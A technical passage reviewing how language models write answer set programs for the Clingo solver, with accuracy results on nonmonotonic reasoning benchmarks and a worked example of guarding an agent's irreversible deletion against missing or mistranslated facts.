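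*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) describes LLM+ASP, a system in which a language model, instead of a person, writes programs in answer set programming (ASP). The model reads a problem and a short guide to ASP, then writes a program. A solver called Clingo runs it and returns the program's conclusions or error messages. The model then either accepts the result or rewrites the program and has Clingo run it again.

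Ishay and Lee tested five models from 2025 on logic puzzles, planning and default reasoning. The table gives the models' average accuracy. The problems in MultiLogicNMR have several extensions and require both cautious and permissive conclusions.

| Test | Model alone | Solver, first program | Solver, with self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, cautious | 59.0% | 80.7% | 90.5% |
| MultiLogicNMR, permissive | 52.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
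| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Average, including puzzles and planning | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% |

Self-correction raised the overall average by 23 points, but much of that came from puzzles and planning. It made almost no difference on the permissive questions. On BoardgameQA it mostly recovered accuracy lost to faulty first programs, and the result was on average no better than asking the models directly. The four reasoning models improved there from 88.0 to 92.0 per cent, while DeepSeek V3, which has no reasoning mode, fell from 71.3 to 44.0. A solver is most useful when a model must track several possible sets of conclusions, and less useful when the problem already states which rule has priority.

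Accuracy also depends on which logic the solver uses. When Ishay and Lee replaced answer set programming with a solver for monotonic logic, accuracy on both kinds of MultiLogicNMR question fell to about 35 per cent, close to guessing. In that logic the models had no direct way to express "unless", and they answered "unknown" to 94.5 per cent of the cautious questions.

In *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, Xiu and Liu (2025) combined a language model with symbolic reasoning to solve defeasible reasoning problems. Their system was about 15 per cent more accurate on average than prompting alone and beat some methods that trained the model further. This is modest evidence that solvers work better than training when the rules are explicit.

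Other systems rely less on the solver. Deveci and colleagues describe LLM-ASPIC+, published by Fang and colleagues in 2026, in which a language model interprets and reasons about the problem, and an ASPIC+ program resolves the conflicts. They also mention ARGUS, by Xiao and Li, which turns a model's explanation of its own answer into a graph of arguments. When new evidence changes which arguments should stand, ARGUS computes the smallest repair.

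### What the solver cannot catch

A solver reliably detects syntax errors but cannot check whether a program describes the situation correctly. On three sets of puzzles, self-correction cut the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because some programs with repaired syntax still misrepresented the puzzle. The model also has to judge when to stop revising. Of the results each model accepted, 5.1 per cent were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.3 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

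Such a mistake could be as small as a mismatched name. If the model translates the engineer's message as `dashboard_cached` but the rule uses `page_cached`, the program still runs and the deletion stays approved. The deletion also stays approved if nobody has written a rule that covers the message. For example, if an engineer reports that the company has lost the key that decrypts its backups, the model can add `key_lost.` to the program, but no rule uses that fact, so `safe_to_delete` still holds.

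Default rules make these omissions dangerous because `not` treats whatever is missing as false. That is convenient for ordinary conclusions and risky for an action that the agent can't undo. The author can reverse the default for that one step by changing the last line of the program:

```
safe_to_delete :- restore_test_passed.
```

A forgotten exception or a mistranslated message is then not enough to get the deletion approved, because the agent must first record a successful test restore. The agent will hold back some deletions that would have been safe, and the software must still check that the recorded test is real and recent.
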